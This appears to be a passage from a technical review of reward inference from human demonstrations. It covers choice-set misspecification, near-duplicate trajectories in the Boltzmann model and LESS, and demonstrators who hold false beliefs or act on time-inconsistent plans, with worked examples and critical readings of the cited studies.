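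That last guarantee depends on the human being perfectly rational. Another user might want none spilled but only be able to spill 50%, 75% or 100%. With $\beta$ = 4, she slips and spills 75% about a quarter of the time. If the robot assumes she could only have spilled 50% or 75%, one such slip lowers its belief in "none" to 0.27, when it should have stayed at 0.50. Assuming too few options can therefore move the robot's belief away from what the user wants, at least after one demonstration.

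### Worse versions of the same demonstration

One way to find out what a user can do is to wait until she has shown it all. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that this could take very long, because she is trying to teach the task and avoids her worst options. With two options whose rewards are 0 and 1, the probability that she shows the worse one at least once in $N$ demonstrations is

$$1 - \left(\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+1}\right)^{N}.$$

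For $\beta$ = 5 and 50 demonstrations, this is only 29%. She reveals less about her limits when she is a more reliable teacher.

Their algorithm instead builds the choice set from the trajectories she demonstrated and altered versions of each one. It then applies Bayes' rule with the Boltzmann model, normalising over only this set. It generates the altered versions in three ways.

- **Noisier:** it deforms the trajectory at random, to imitate small slips such as pressing the joystick up instead of right.
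- **Sparser:** it searches for joystick inputs $U$ that produce a similar trajectory with less effort, by minimising $\|\xi - g(U)\|^2 + \lambda\|U\|_1^2$. Here $\xi$ is her trajectory, $g(U)$ is the trajectory the inputs would produce, and $\lambda$ sets how much similarity to give up for fewer or smaller inputs.
- **Steadier:** it replaces the second term with $\lambda\sum_t\|u^t - u^{t-1}\|^2$, which penalises changes from one input to the next, because holding the joystick still is easier than adjusting it constantly.

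All three remove some of the skill or effort from the demonstration. If the cup would have tipped further with less effort, she was probably trying to keep it upright. We could use the same reasoning to recognise someone who was trying to pour the coffee out and managed only 75%, since she would have spilled less with less effort.

But less effort can give a better result by accident. If moving the arm tilts the cup, a sparser version that moves the arm less might keep the cup more level than she did. The robot would count this version against her. The similarity term discourages large changes but doesn't rule them out.

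Jonnavittula and Losey tested the algorithm in four environments on simulated humans with limited sight or control. The human steering a point past lava could see only a short distance, and the one driving three race cars could control only one at a time. Those balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft could change inputs only at limited intervals. The researchers compared the algorithm with a robot that knew the true choice set, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with every possible demonstration in the set, and a version of D-REX, which learns from noise-degraded demonstrations. The new algorithm inferred what the simulated humans wanted despite their poor demonstrations. Across the environments, the robot that included every possible demonstration was overconfident and the two with small sets were too cautious, as the propositions predict. The researchers wrote the list of possible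 reward functions for each environment by hand.

They then ran a study with 10 students at Virginia Tech, who used a two-axis joystick to control an arm with seven joints. Each participant gave three to five demonstrations of three tasks:

- dropping rubbish in a bin behind an obstacle, which required rotating the arm, although the joystick controlled only the position of its hand;
- stacking a marker precisely while the researchers added noise to the arm's movements;
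- carrying coffee upright when moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup.

The new algorithm had lower regret (the true reward of the best trajectory minus that of the trajectory the robot learned) than the other two methods, and it estimated the reward weights more accurately. The robot that assumed every option was open to participants copied their flawed demonstrations, while noisy alternatives alone were not enough to show what participants meant. Participants also rated the new algorithm higher in a survey, and the differences were statistically significant.

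This is good evidence that the method can help when a user can't do what she wants, but every task was designed to create that situation. The study therefore didn't test experts or users who intended exactly what they showed, and a small assumed set is most likely to cause problems for them. The researchers imposed the limitations on students, so the results may not carry over to people with motor impairments, for whom assistive arms are intended. The algorithm also has settings that may need tuning for each environment.

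### Too many options or too few

Freedman and colleagues tentatively advise the opposite, erring towards a large assumed set. In their experiments, larger sets tended to make the robot too unsure, whereas Jonnavittula and Losey prove that larger sets make it too sure.

The coffee example shows both effects. With the user's real options, the entropy of the robot's belief is 0.84 bits. Adding the 50% option raises it to 1 bit, so the robot is less confident than it should be. Adding the 25% option returns it to 0.84 bits, so the robot is as confident as it should be, but in the wrong hypothesis. Adding the 0% option lowers it to 0.53 bits, making the robot overconfident. The extra options first flatten the belief and then reverse it. Jonnavittula and Losey's proof rules out this gradual flattening because it assumes a perfectly rational human, so each reward function either fits completely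 or fails.

A different explanation is needed for Freedman and colleagues' cases in which the human had the best option and the robot added only worse ones. Extra options lower the probability of the demonstration under every hypothesis, but Bayes' rule cancels whatever reduction the hypotheses share. This is why going from five options to 101 left the belief at 0.12. The number of choices the robot can imagine therefore doesn't alone explain why it is less sure, although a forum post, *Introduction to choice set misspecification in reward*, suggests that it does.

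Near-ties are a more plausible cause. Suppose a skilled user spills nothing but moves slowly, and the robot is unsure whether she cares about spilling or speed. Her only alternative was 0.25 worse on spilling and 0.25 better on speed, so with $\beta$ = 4 the robot's belief that she cares about spilling is 0.73. Now the robot adds a path that is 0.25 worse on spilling and 0.5 worse on speed. She would reject it under either hypothesis, but someone who cared about spilling would choose it by mistake more often than someone who cared about speed. Her not choosing it is therefore slight evidence against the true hypothesis, and the belief falls to 0.69. A perfectly rational human would never choose the extra path, so adding it would not change the belief.

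The choice of option set depends mainly on which users the robot will have. Freedman and colleagues favour a large set partly because it makes one helpful kind of mismatch more likely, in which the robot assumes extra options but the human still had the best one. For example, if an expert could spill 0% or 25% and spills nothing, the robot's belief in "none" is 0.73 with her real options and 0.98 with the full range, because the added options are all worse than what she did. The beginner never had the best option, and the options added in her case are all better than what she did, so enlarging the set cannot make the mismatch helpful.

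Freedman and colleagues' other reason, their warning against sets that leave out options a person rejected, still applies to her. If the robot assumes the full range except for 100%, the only option she rejected, its belief in "none" falls from 0.12 to 0.05. Jonnavittula and Losey's method fits this warning, since it is meant to include worse versions of her demonstration and leave out better ones she couldn't manage. If everything in the assumed set really was open to her, the case falls into a class where Freedman and colleagues found much lower mean regret. The disagreement is therefore mostly about options the person may not have been able to choose.

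Economists have a stronger argument for leaving those options out. They call the Boltzmann model the multinomial logit. In *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*, Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020) explain that adding options people didn't have biases the estimated preferences, even with more data. Using only some of the options they did have need not cause any bias, because in this model the ratio between the probabilities of two options doesn't depend on what else is available. This difference has been known since work by Daniel McFadden in 1978. For example, the user who slipped and spilled 75% spills 50% nearly three times as often as she spills 75%, so a robot that assumes only those two options, and discards any demonstration that spills 100%, will eventually learn what she wants.

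Crawford and colleagues measured the bias in simulations in which people chose among up to five options and the true preference weight was 2. When 10% of people lacked one random option but the analyst assumed they had all five, the average estimate was 1.78. When 30% of people had only two options, it was 0.86. These errors weaken the estimated preference without reversing it, but most of the simulated people had every option, while a beginner with a joystick always lacks the best options.

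An analyst who uses a smaller set must be equally likely to use it whichever of its members the person chose. Crawford and colleagues initially missed this condition and explain it in *Correction for Craword, Griffith and Iaria (2021)* (2022). Suppose someone buys product 1 and then product 2, and the analyst assumes she could have bought any sequence of those two products. If she had bought product 1 twice, the same rule would have produced a set containing only that sequence. The corrected rule compares her purchases only with sequences that would have led to the same set.

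Jonnavittula and Losey's algorithm also builds the set from the person's choice, so McFadden's result doesn't guarantee that it works. For example, a robot might always assume that the user's only alternative was to spill another quarter of the cup. A user who wants all the coffee spilled and can spill 50%, 75% or 100% will, with $\beta$ = 4, fall short about a third of the time. Each time she does, the robot treats it as evidence that she wants none spilled. When she spills everything, she couldn't have spilled more, so the robot has no alternative to compare with and learns nothing. With enough demonstrations, it becomes certain of the opposite of what she wants.

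The real algorithm doesn't follow such a one-sided rule, because its alternatives depend on how the arm responds to different inputs. But it doesn't ensure that they are balanced. The practical effect may be small. In Crawford and colleagues' simulations, sets that broke the condition gave errors of around 1%, compared with 36% from assuming that everyone had all five options when half the people lacked one.

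### What the controls allow

*Robots That Know What to Ask* treats a feature that varies widely between demonstrations as one the person may have neglected, and has the robot ask for new demonstrations that attend to it. But if the beginner spills about 75% of the coffee every time, the amount spilled hardly varies, so the robot could mistake it for something she controlled on purpose. Even if the robot did ask for another demonstration, she would probably spill the coffee again.

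If the designer knows the limits of the controls, the robot can distinguish some movements the user couldn't make from those the user didn't want. *Interface-Aware Trajectory Reconstruction of Limited Demonstrations for Robot Learning* (Barsoum, Nejati Javaremi and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that does this for a joystick and a sip-and-puff device, which people operate by breathing into a tube. The joystick can move the arm forwards and sideways at once, so if a user moves it forwards and then sideways, the algorithm treats the corner as deliberate and keeps it. The sip-and-puff device moves the arm in only one direction at a time, so the algorithm attributes the same corner to the device and replaces it with a diagonal. It doesn't merge movements made close to an obstacle or while the gripper is opening or closing, since the task may require them to be separate.

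Across six everyday tasks, the reconstructed movements took 26% less time than the originals for the joystick and 33% less for the sip-and-puff device. The paths were 12% and 24% shorter. A standard smoothing filter saved no time and shortened the paths by at most a few per cent. However, some policies trained on the reconstructions failed because they pushed the arm past the limits of its joints. An arm without those limits completed all three tasks the researchers tried on it.

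A user may not have wanted the faster movements, and the algorithm can't yet recognise when a sip-and-puff user would have chosen the corner anyway. One of the researchers, who was not a disabled user of the device, gave all the demonstrations. Barsoum and colleagues plan to test the method with the people it is meant for. Their algorithm also corrects only for limits built into the controls. Two people with the same joystick can differ greatly in how level they can keep a cup, and the joystick's design gives no information about that difference.

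## Many similar routes on one side

Even with a complete list of the options a person had, a robot can misread her choice, because the Boltzmann model counts every option separately. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which someone can reach a goal by going left or right. The two routes are equally good, so the model gives each a probability of 0.5. If two more routes are added on the right, nearly the same as the existing one and just as good, the probability of going left falls to 0.25, although neither the left route nor the person has changed.

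This problem arises constantly in robotics because an arm's possible movements form a continuum. A path through open space has far more near-copies than one that squeezes between two obstacles.

### The duplicates problem

The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, in a review of the book in which Luce set out the axiom behind the Boltzmann rule. His example was a choice between a Debussy quartet and Beethoven's eighth symphony under two different conductors. The better-known version, which Blavatskyy (2023) recounts, uses buses. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a blue bus half the time. If an otherwise identical red bus starts running, we would expect her to keep driving half the time and split her other trips between the buses. But Luce's axiom keeps the ratio of car to blue bus at one, and the red bus is as attractive as the blue one, so the predicted share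 of trips for each option is a third.

The same thing happens with text. Pitis imagines a language model choosing among 11 equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The Boltzmann rule gives the ten paraphrases a combined 91% of the probability and the one distinct answer 9%.

The action-by-action model that Ziebart and colleagues criticised can give the answer Debreu wanted. If the two routes that share their first stretch are near-copies, the third route should get half the probability, and the model assigns it half. But the match is accidental, because the model's probabilities depend on where routes divide.

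Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, propose a rule designed to handle duplicate options. A person first chooses an attribute, such as "bus" or "train", with probability proportional to its value, and then chooses among the options that have it. If "bus" has a value of 3 and "train" has a value of 2, she takes a bus 60% of the time whether there is one bus or three identical ones, in which case she takes each 20% of the time.

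### Dividing by the crowd

Bobu and colleagues adapt this rule to trajectories in two steps. They begin by treating the features of a trajectory as its attribute, so that the person chooses a set of feature values and then picks at random among the trajectories that share it. Write $\phi(\xi)$ for the features of trajectory $\xi$, and $n(\xi)$ for the number of trajectories with exactly those features. With $\beta$ absorbed into the reward,

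$$P(\xi) = \frac{\exp\big(r(\phi(\xi))\big)}{\sum_{\phi'} \exp\big(r(\phi')\big)} \cdot \frac{1}{n(\xi)},$$

where the sum counts each distinct set of feature values once. If no two trajectories share their features, this is the Boltzmann model again.

Trajectories in a continuous space hardly ever match exactly, so the next step replaces the count with a density. Each trajectory $\bar\xi$ adds to the crowd around $\xi$ according to how similar it is:

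$$P(\xi) \propto \frac{\exp\big(r(\phi(\xi))\big)}{\sum_{\bar\xi} s(\xi, \bar\xi)}, \qquad s(\xi, \bar\xi) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(\xi) - \phi(\bar\xi)\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

In the LESS model, short for "limiting errors due to similar selections", an exact copy adds 1 to a trajectory's density and a very different trajectory adds almost nothing. If the three right-hand routes have identical features, each has a density of 3, and the model gives 1/2 to the left and 1/6 to each route on the right. If each pair of right-hand routes has a similarity of only 0.5, each route has a density of 2, and the left gets 0.4.

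The bandwidth, $\sigma$, sets how close two trajectories must be to count as similar. In a finite sample without exact copies, the correction disappears when the bandwidth is very small or very large, because the trajectories are then all unique or all alike, and so have the same density. Bobu and colleagues choose the bandwidth that makes the sampled trajectories most probable under the estimated density. Their printed formula includes each trajectory's similarity to itself, which grows without limit as the bandwidth shrinks, so the formula has a maximum only if that term is left out or the bandwidth has a lower limit.

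### What 77 people chose

Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 participants online to see which model describes people better, and excluded three who failed an attention check. Each participant saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and chose a route. The control group had one good route on each side, and 47.5% went left. The other group had the same two routes plus two more good ones on the right.

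The researchers included a control group because they couldn't know what else people cared about, such as a general preference for one side. The group's choices imply that the left route was 0.905 times as attractive as the right one. With three routes on the right, the Boltzmann model predicts that 0.905/(0.905 + 3), or 23%, will go left. LESS treats the three as copies, so it predicts 47.5%, the same as with one route on each side. The observed share was 41%, which differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS one.

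The evidence is weaker than it sounds. The second group had only 37 people, and the test treats the control group's 47.5% as exact, although it comes from 40 people. When error in both groups is included, the p-value against the Boltzmann model is about 0.08. The best estimate is that people treated the three routes as if they were 1.3 routes, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 3.3. Participants also favoured one of the right-hand routes over the other two, which neither model predicts.

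If people do group routes in this way, a Boltzmann learner will get their preferences wrong. Given only the second group's choices, it would infer that the left route is about twice as attractive as each route on the right, even though the control group slightly preferred the right. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route-choice research, warns more generally that two methods can produce the same behaviour even though the reward means something different in each.

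### When crowding changes the inference

Bobu and colleagues argue that the Boltzmann model learns too little from a demonstration in a crowded region and too much from one in a sparse region. They reason that many good alternatives lower the probability of the demonstration. That can't be the whole explanation, because Bayes' rule cancels any reduction that all the hypotheses share, as it did for the 101 levels of spilled coffee.

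Suppose a robot considers two hypotheses, that a person prefers the left or that she prefers the right. Her preferred side is worth 1 to her and the other 0. Let $\beta$ = 1, with an even prior. Group identical routes together, and let $n_g$ be the number of routes in group $g$. After a demonstration $d$, the odds on "left" against "right" are

$$\exp\big(r_{\text{left}}(d) - r_{\text{right}}(d)\big) \cdot \frac{\sum_g n_g \exp\big(r_{\text{right}}(g)\big)}{\sum_g n_g \exp\big(r_{\text{left}}(g)\big)}.$$

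The first factor no longer depends on the number of copies of $d$. Crowding affects only the second factor, the ratio of the normalisers, and LESS removes this effect by setting every $n_g$ to 1. The table shows what the Boltzmann model infers as the number of routes on the right grows.

| Routes on the right | Belief in "prefers left" after she goes left | Belief in "prefers right" after she goes right |
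|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.51 |

LESS gives 0.73 throughout. With 100 routes on the right, the Boltzmann robot learns almost nothing when she takes one of them, because it expected her to go right whatever her preferences were. When she goes left, it assumes that she turned down 100 separate chances to go right.

More demonstrations can make the error worse. Suppose there are five routes on the right, and she prefers the right but thinks of them as one route. She then goes right 73% of the time. The Boltzmann robot predicts that someone who prefers the right will go right 93% of the time, and that someone who prefers the left will still go right 65% of the time. Her behaviour fits the wrong hypothesis better, and with enough demonstrations the robot becomes certain that she prefers the left.

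The Boltzmann model can also learn too little from a choice in a sparse region. This happens when the question is whether she avoids the obstacle. If she does, going left or right is worth 1 and going through the obstacle is worth 0; if she likes going through it, the values are reversed. She goes left. With one route on each side and one through the middle, the belief that she avoids the obstacle should be 0.67. With three routes on the right, the model gives 0.61, because someone avoiding the obstacle could just as well have gone right, and the model counts that possibility three times.

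Extra copies therefore count against whichever hypothesis makes the crowded group more likely to be chosen. If both hypotheses make it equally likely, neither the copies nor the correction has any effect. Bobu and colleagues' description holds when the demonstration counts against the crowded routes, as in the table. This is common but not guaranteed.

Bobu and colleagues generated 1,200 sets of simulated demonstrations from each model in a grid with two objects, then used both models to infer the reward from each set. Each model did better on the demonstrations it had generated, so the correction in LESS is only as good as its description of people. In one set where the Boltzmann model did better, two paths in a crowded region ran closer to the lower object, while the others kept away from both objects. LESS left it uncertain whether the person minded the lower object. The Boltzmann model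 gave the two crowded paths little weight and reached the right answer with high confidence, but it would have been confidently wrong if those two paths had been in the sparse region instead.

### How sampling picks the rejected options

When a robot estimates the normaliser from a sample of trajectories, the sample determines which alternatives the robot treats the person as having rejected, and how many times. Suppose left and right routes are equally common, the robot draws ten routes to stand for all of them, and the person goes left. If the robot draws three left routes and seven right, the Boltzmann belief that she prefers left is 0.80. If it draws seven left and three right, the belief is 0.65. A split at least that uneven happens about a third of the time. LESS gives 0.73 for either sample.

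Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people who physically guided a seven-jointed robot arm as it carried a coffee mug. The tasks were to keep the mug close to the table, away from a laptop or away from the person's body. For each demonstration, the researchers computed the normaliser from 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 sampled trajectories. They drew ten samples of each size and measured how much the ten resulting beliefs differed.

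On the laptop task, LESS gave significantly more consistent beliefs than the other model with up to 100 samples. With 300 or more, the two were about equally consistent. LESS had a similar advantage on the table task, but on the task about the person's body, the models differed significantly only at 1,000 samples.

The study measured consistency rather than accuracy because nobody knew the participants' true reward functions. Consistency doesn't establish accuracy, since a robot that ignored the demonstrations entirely would have been perfectly consistent.

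The result reversed when Bobu and colleagues pooled all 12 people's demonstrations to learn what the average user wanted. LESS was now the less consistent model with the smallest samples, and the two converged as the samples grew. The researchers suggest that some of the 12 demonstrations are likely to fall in sparse regions, and that these dominate the Boltzmann inference whichever sample the robot draws. The left-right example shows how this could happen, since with three routes on the right, it takes almost three trips to the right to cancel one trip to the left. Bobu and colleagues leave open whether the pooled Boltzmann beliefs were also more accurate, and the example of the person with five routes on the right shows that a robot can settle on a stable answer that is wrong.

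Better sampling solves only part of the problem. Hoegerman and Losey propose a method, Double Metropolis-Hastings, that avoids calculating the normaliser. For each reward function it considers, the robot generates a trajectory that a person with that reward might have shown and compares it with the real demonstrations, so that the normalisers cancel. In three simulated tasks with 100 simulated humans each, this method recovered the reward weights more accurately than the three simpler approximations. It also did best in a study where ten people corrected a robot arm by hand. A more accurate normaliser removes the error that comes from which trajectories happen to be sampled, but this method generates its trajectories from the Boltzmann model, so near-copies still count separately.

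### Similar in what respect?

LESS needs features that capture what people treat as similar, even if those features have no effect on the reward. In the online study, all four good routes had the same length and avoided the obstacle. If a robot described them only by length and contact with the obstacle, their features would be identical. LESS would then divide all four by the same density, and the left route would again get about a quarter of the probability. To separate left from right, the robot needs a feature for position.

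Bobu and colleagues tested a milder version of this by simulating people who also grouped paths by average position, a feature the robot didn't take into account. LESS still inferred the reward better than the Boltzmann model. However, if a hidden feature made every path look different to the person, she would behave as the Boltzmann model predicts, and the correction could make the inference worse. One fallback is to compare whole trajectories instead of features.

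Gul and colleagues point out that whether two options are duplicates depends on the chooser, so a list of physical features can't settle it. Red and blue buses are not duplicates for someone who cares about colour. Options can also overlap only partly. In one of their examples, a traveller is indifferent between two destinations and doesn't care about airlines. One airline flies to both destinations, and two others fly to one each. She chooses the first airline three-quarters of the time against either rival. When all three are available, she chooses it half the time, whereas Luce's rule would predict 60%.

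Explicit comparisons show a learner which alternatives people considered, but near-copies can still distort what it infers when people disagree. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) studies the standard way of learning a reward for language models from pairwise judgements. When the data cover every pair equally, this method ranks answers by their average win rate. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers B, A, C, another 25% rank them A, C, B, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Answer A wins 62.5% of its comparisons and B wins 60%. Adding a near-copy of B, which ties with B, lowers A's rate to 55% and B's to 56.7%, so B moves ahead.

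Procaccia and colleagues give less weight to answers that resemble others in the data, and prove that near-copies then have little effect on the learned reward. In a test with language models as the judges, copies changed the standard method's output significantly more than theirs. The proof assumes that people value similar answers almost equally. That assumption fails if the similarity measure puts two answers close together when they differ only by the word "not".

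## A demonstrator with false beliefs or inconsistent plans

A demonstrator can notice every option, be able to carry out any of them, and still end up with something she didn't want, because she is mistaken about where an action leads or abandons her plan partway through. The learner then sees a trajectory the demonstrator never meant to choose. These errors tend to repeat, so collecting more demonstrations doesn't average them out as it would random slips.

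### A walk to lunch

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a neighbourhood with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Alice starts along the shortest route to the cafe, but it passes one of the donut shops, and she goes in. She would have gone to the other branch, which was closer to where she started, if she had wanted donuts all along, and she would have kept walking if she had wanted the cafe. A standard noisy-choice model therefore has to treat part of the walk as a random mistake.

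Evans and colleagues explain it as temptation, using a model called hyperbolic discounting. A reward that is $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value, where $k$ measures impatience. Someone who discounts this way might take 100 dollars today over 110 tomorrow, yet prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30. When the 30th day comes, she changes her mind and takes the 100.

The model gives each action an expected utility:

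$$\mathrm{EU}_{d}(s,a) = \frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{EU}_{d+1}(s',a')\big]$$

Here $U(s,a)$ is the utility of taking action $a$ in state $s$, $s'$ is the state that follows, and $a'$ is the action she expects to take there. She chooses by the Boltzmann rule, using these utilities in place of rewards. A naive planner predicts $a'$ by assuming that her future self will weigh the options as she does now, while a sophisticated planner knows that her future self will discount rewards by their delay from that later time.

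Suppose that donuts are worth 6, the cafe is worth 14 and $k$ = 1. The distances below are made up for illustration.

| Plan | Steps away | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut shop | 3 | 1.50 |
| Donut shop on the way to the cafe | 4 | 1.20 |
| Cafe by the short route | 6 | 2.00 |
| Cafe by the long route | 8 | 1.56 |

Alice is naive, so she sets off for the cafe by the short route. At the door of the donut shop, donuts are worth their full 6 to her, while the cafe, two steps further on, is worth about 4.67, so she goes in. Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated. She foresees that she would stop for donuts on the short route, so she takes the long route and has lunch at the cafe.

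We can also work backwards from the walks to how much Alice and Beth value the cafe. If donuts are worth 6, Alice must value the cafe at more than 10.5, or she would have headed for the nearer donut shop, and at less than 18, or she would have resisted the donuts. Beth must value it at between 13.5 and 18, because above 18 she could have trusted herself on the short route. Similarly, in Evans and colleagues' model, if Alice is naive, she must prefer the cafe to donuts, but not by too much.

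### Temptation or a false belief

Beth's long route passes the noodle shop. If the shop is closed and she may not know it, she may also have wanted noodles, found the door locked and settled for the cafe. The model therefore gives the walker her own probabilities for which restaurants are open, which she updates by Bayes' rule as she goes. If she was fairly sure that the noodle shop was open, her route is most plausible when noodles are her favourite, but we learn nothing from the route about her liking for noodles if she knew the shop was closed.

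The peanut shopper chose from fewer options than were really available, but Beth may have been choosing from a set that included a lunch nobody could buy. An observer who knows the shop is closed and lists only real options could never discover that she likes noodles.

Evans and colleagues infer tastes, beliefs, impatience and noise together, with a uniform prior over a bounded range for each. In one test, the same person eats donuts at two of three lunches and once takes Beth's long route to the cafe. A model without time-inconsistency infers that she prefers donuts and treats the cafe visit as noise. The full model assigns a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the cafe, because people who want donuts don't usually take a longer route to avoid them.

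The researchers then asked people to interpret the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 participants learned that the walker knew the neighbourhood and had chosen the cafe twice before. They gave the highest ratings to the explanation that Alice had given in to temptation and that Beth had avoided it. In the second, 71 participants without this background wrote their own explanations. They cited false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation, as the model predicted. For each walk, the three leading kinds of explanation were the same for the model and the participants, but there were only four kinds, so this may mean little more than that the same kind came last for both.

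For the three lunches, 54% of 50 participants thought the walker preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues present this as a match for the model's estimate of 0.59. They report a 95% margin of 7 percentage points, but the margin for 27 people out of 50 should be about 14 points, so the result is consistent with an even split. It is still evidence against simply counting meals, which would have favoured donuts. All three experiments compare the model with people's guesses about an imaginary walker, who has no true preferences to check against.

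A model can also predict someone's errors without revealing what she wants. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, predict a person's whole policy instead of separate trajectories, so after one mistake their model assigns a higher probability to the same mistake in future. Their model predicts behaviour as well as models that imitate people, using far less data. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes she could quit. We could correctly predict that she will smoke tomorrow and still be wrong about what she values.

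### A lander that falls too fast

A demonstrator may be wrong about what the controls do. A driver may skid on ice because she expected the brakes to work as usual. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) assume that such a person acts almost optimally for the world as she imagines it. If the learner can work out how she thinks the controls behave, it can also work out where she was trying to go.

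Their method starts from the value a person assigns to an action:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

$T$ gives the probability of each next state, $R$ is the reward, $V(s')$ is the value of continuing from the next state, and $\gamma$ discounts future value. The person again chooses by the Boltzmann rule. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning uses the real physics for $T$ and solves for $R$. Reddy and colleagues first give people tasks with known rewards and solve for $T$, the physics that would make their actions sensible. They can then use that $T$ to interpret the same people's behaviour when the goal is unknown.

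One task isn't enough to infer what a player believes about a game's physics. If she always flies to the same flag, her actions fit the belief that every key takes her there. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different goals, and sometimes also assume that the physics she imagines resembles the real physics.

One method learns what a user believes about the effects of their actions. In a test with simulated users, the keys were scrambled, so that pressing "left" might move the user down. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the users' rewards, but succeeded once it used the beliefs about the keys that the method had learned. In another simulation, the user believed that objects stop as soon as you stop pushing them, and the method recovered that belief.

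In the user study, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. After a short practice, each person played 45 rounds without help and 45 with it. The landing site had nine possible positions, and the researchers varied which condition came first so that practice wouldn't favour either one. The learned physics ran slower than the real game, which fits the players' habit of crashing as if they had underestimated gravity.

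The assistance used this slower physics to work out where the player expected a key press to take the craft, then chose the action that would bring the craft closest to that outcome in the real game. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often, and both differences were significant. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

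This shows that the learned physics was useful, but not necessarily that players believed in it. Someone who understands the game perfectly but reacts late would also play as if it ran slower. Assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, and simply slowing the game down might have helped as well, but the study had no condition that tested this. The researchers inferred unknown rewards only in simulation, not from real people.

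### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Evans and colleagues chose the possible biases in advance, and Reddy and colleagues relied on tasks with known rewards. Learning a person's goals and errors together from her behaviour alone would be more convenient. Reddy and colleagues tried a method that does this for the user with scrambled keys, and it performed better than chance but much worse than their own.

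Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that more data would not solve the problem. They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is her reward function and $p$ is a planner that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her biases, false beliefs and lapses. An observer sees only the behaviour, $p(R)$, and has to infer both $p$ and $R$ from it.

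Any reward function fits any behaviour, because some planner ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so watching her for longer cannot help. If the observer can't rule out any reward function, then whatever a robot does, its regret under one of them is at least half the largest regret possible.

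The Boltzmann model contains a small version of the problem. Its formula depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the reward, so reversing the sign of both leaves the predicted choices unchanged. A diner with $\beta$ = 1 who values soup at 2, salad at 1 and steak at 0 has the same probability of ordering each dish as a diner with $\beta$ = -1 who values them at -2, -1 and 0. Both usually order soup, which the first diner likes most and the second likes least. Researchers exclude the second diner by assuming that $\beta$ is positive.

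A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. But Alice's walk also has some very simple explanations that nobody would accept:

- She has no preferences and would take this route whatever she wanted.
- She wants to take exactly the steps she took, and always takes the step she likes best.
- She hates every step she took, and always takes the step she likes least.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Starting from any pair $(p, R)$ that fits, a short piece of code can run the planner on the reward to get the behaviour. Another short piece can turn that behaviour into any of the three explanations above. So for some small constant $c$,

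$$K(\text{unacceptable explanation}) \le K(p, R) + c.$$

This holds for every pair that fits, including the simplest, so the unacceptable explanations are all within $c$ of the simplest one in complexity. Reversing the signs of the planner and the reward is also a short operation. A sensible account of someone's goals is therefore about as simple as one in which she wants the opposite and always fails to get it.

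The proof requires a reasonable programming language, in which these operations are short. Someone could design a language that expresses the correct explanation in a single character, but only if they already knew the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct explanation is much more complex than the unacceptable ones, because it has to specify every bias in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even if this conjecture is wrong, we still can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

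To escape this problem, a learner needs what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational, held independently of observed behaviour. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. This gives Evans and colleagues a better reason to compare their model with human judges. The comparison can show whether the model makes the same assumptions as people, although it can't show that the model is right about the walker.

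Looking inside the decision-maker might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls with a very strong hand after her opponent, Bob, has been betting confidently. She may want to win money and think, based on her cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. If we could read her decision procedure, we could see whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour. But we would still need to know which parts of the procedure represented the cards and which represented Bob, and that is hard to establish in a brain.

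### Learning from people whose goals are known

One source of the missing information is people whose goals the learner already knows. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on pairs of behaviour and reward. Given some trajectories and a state, the network predicts the reward in that state. Unlike Reddy and colleagues, they don't model how the goal led to the behaviour.

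Schwarzer and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate to explain why a fixed error model is risky. The result is that the Boltzmann model reliably leads to the right optimal behaviour only if people take the best action most often. The walker who ate donuts at two lunches out of three does not meet that condition if she really prefers the cafe.

With enough data, a sufficiently flexible network and successful training, the method converges on the average of the reward functions that could explain the behaviour. Acting on that average gives the highest expected reward possible given the evidence. The guarantee also requires new people to come from the same population as those in the training data, with the same goals and the same kinds of errors.

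The tests used a simulated robot arm. In one, the demonstrator only gestured, reaching towards the place where an object should go without picking it up. The score measured how close the robot brought the object to its goal, with 1 meaning that the object was there throughout. Robots trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, those trained on the true reward scored 0.90, and three methods that imitate demonstrations scored zero or below.

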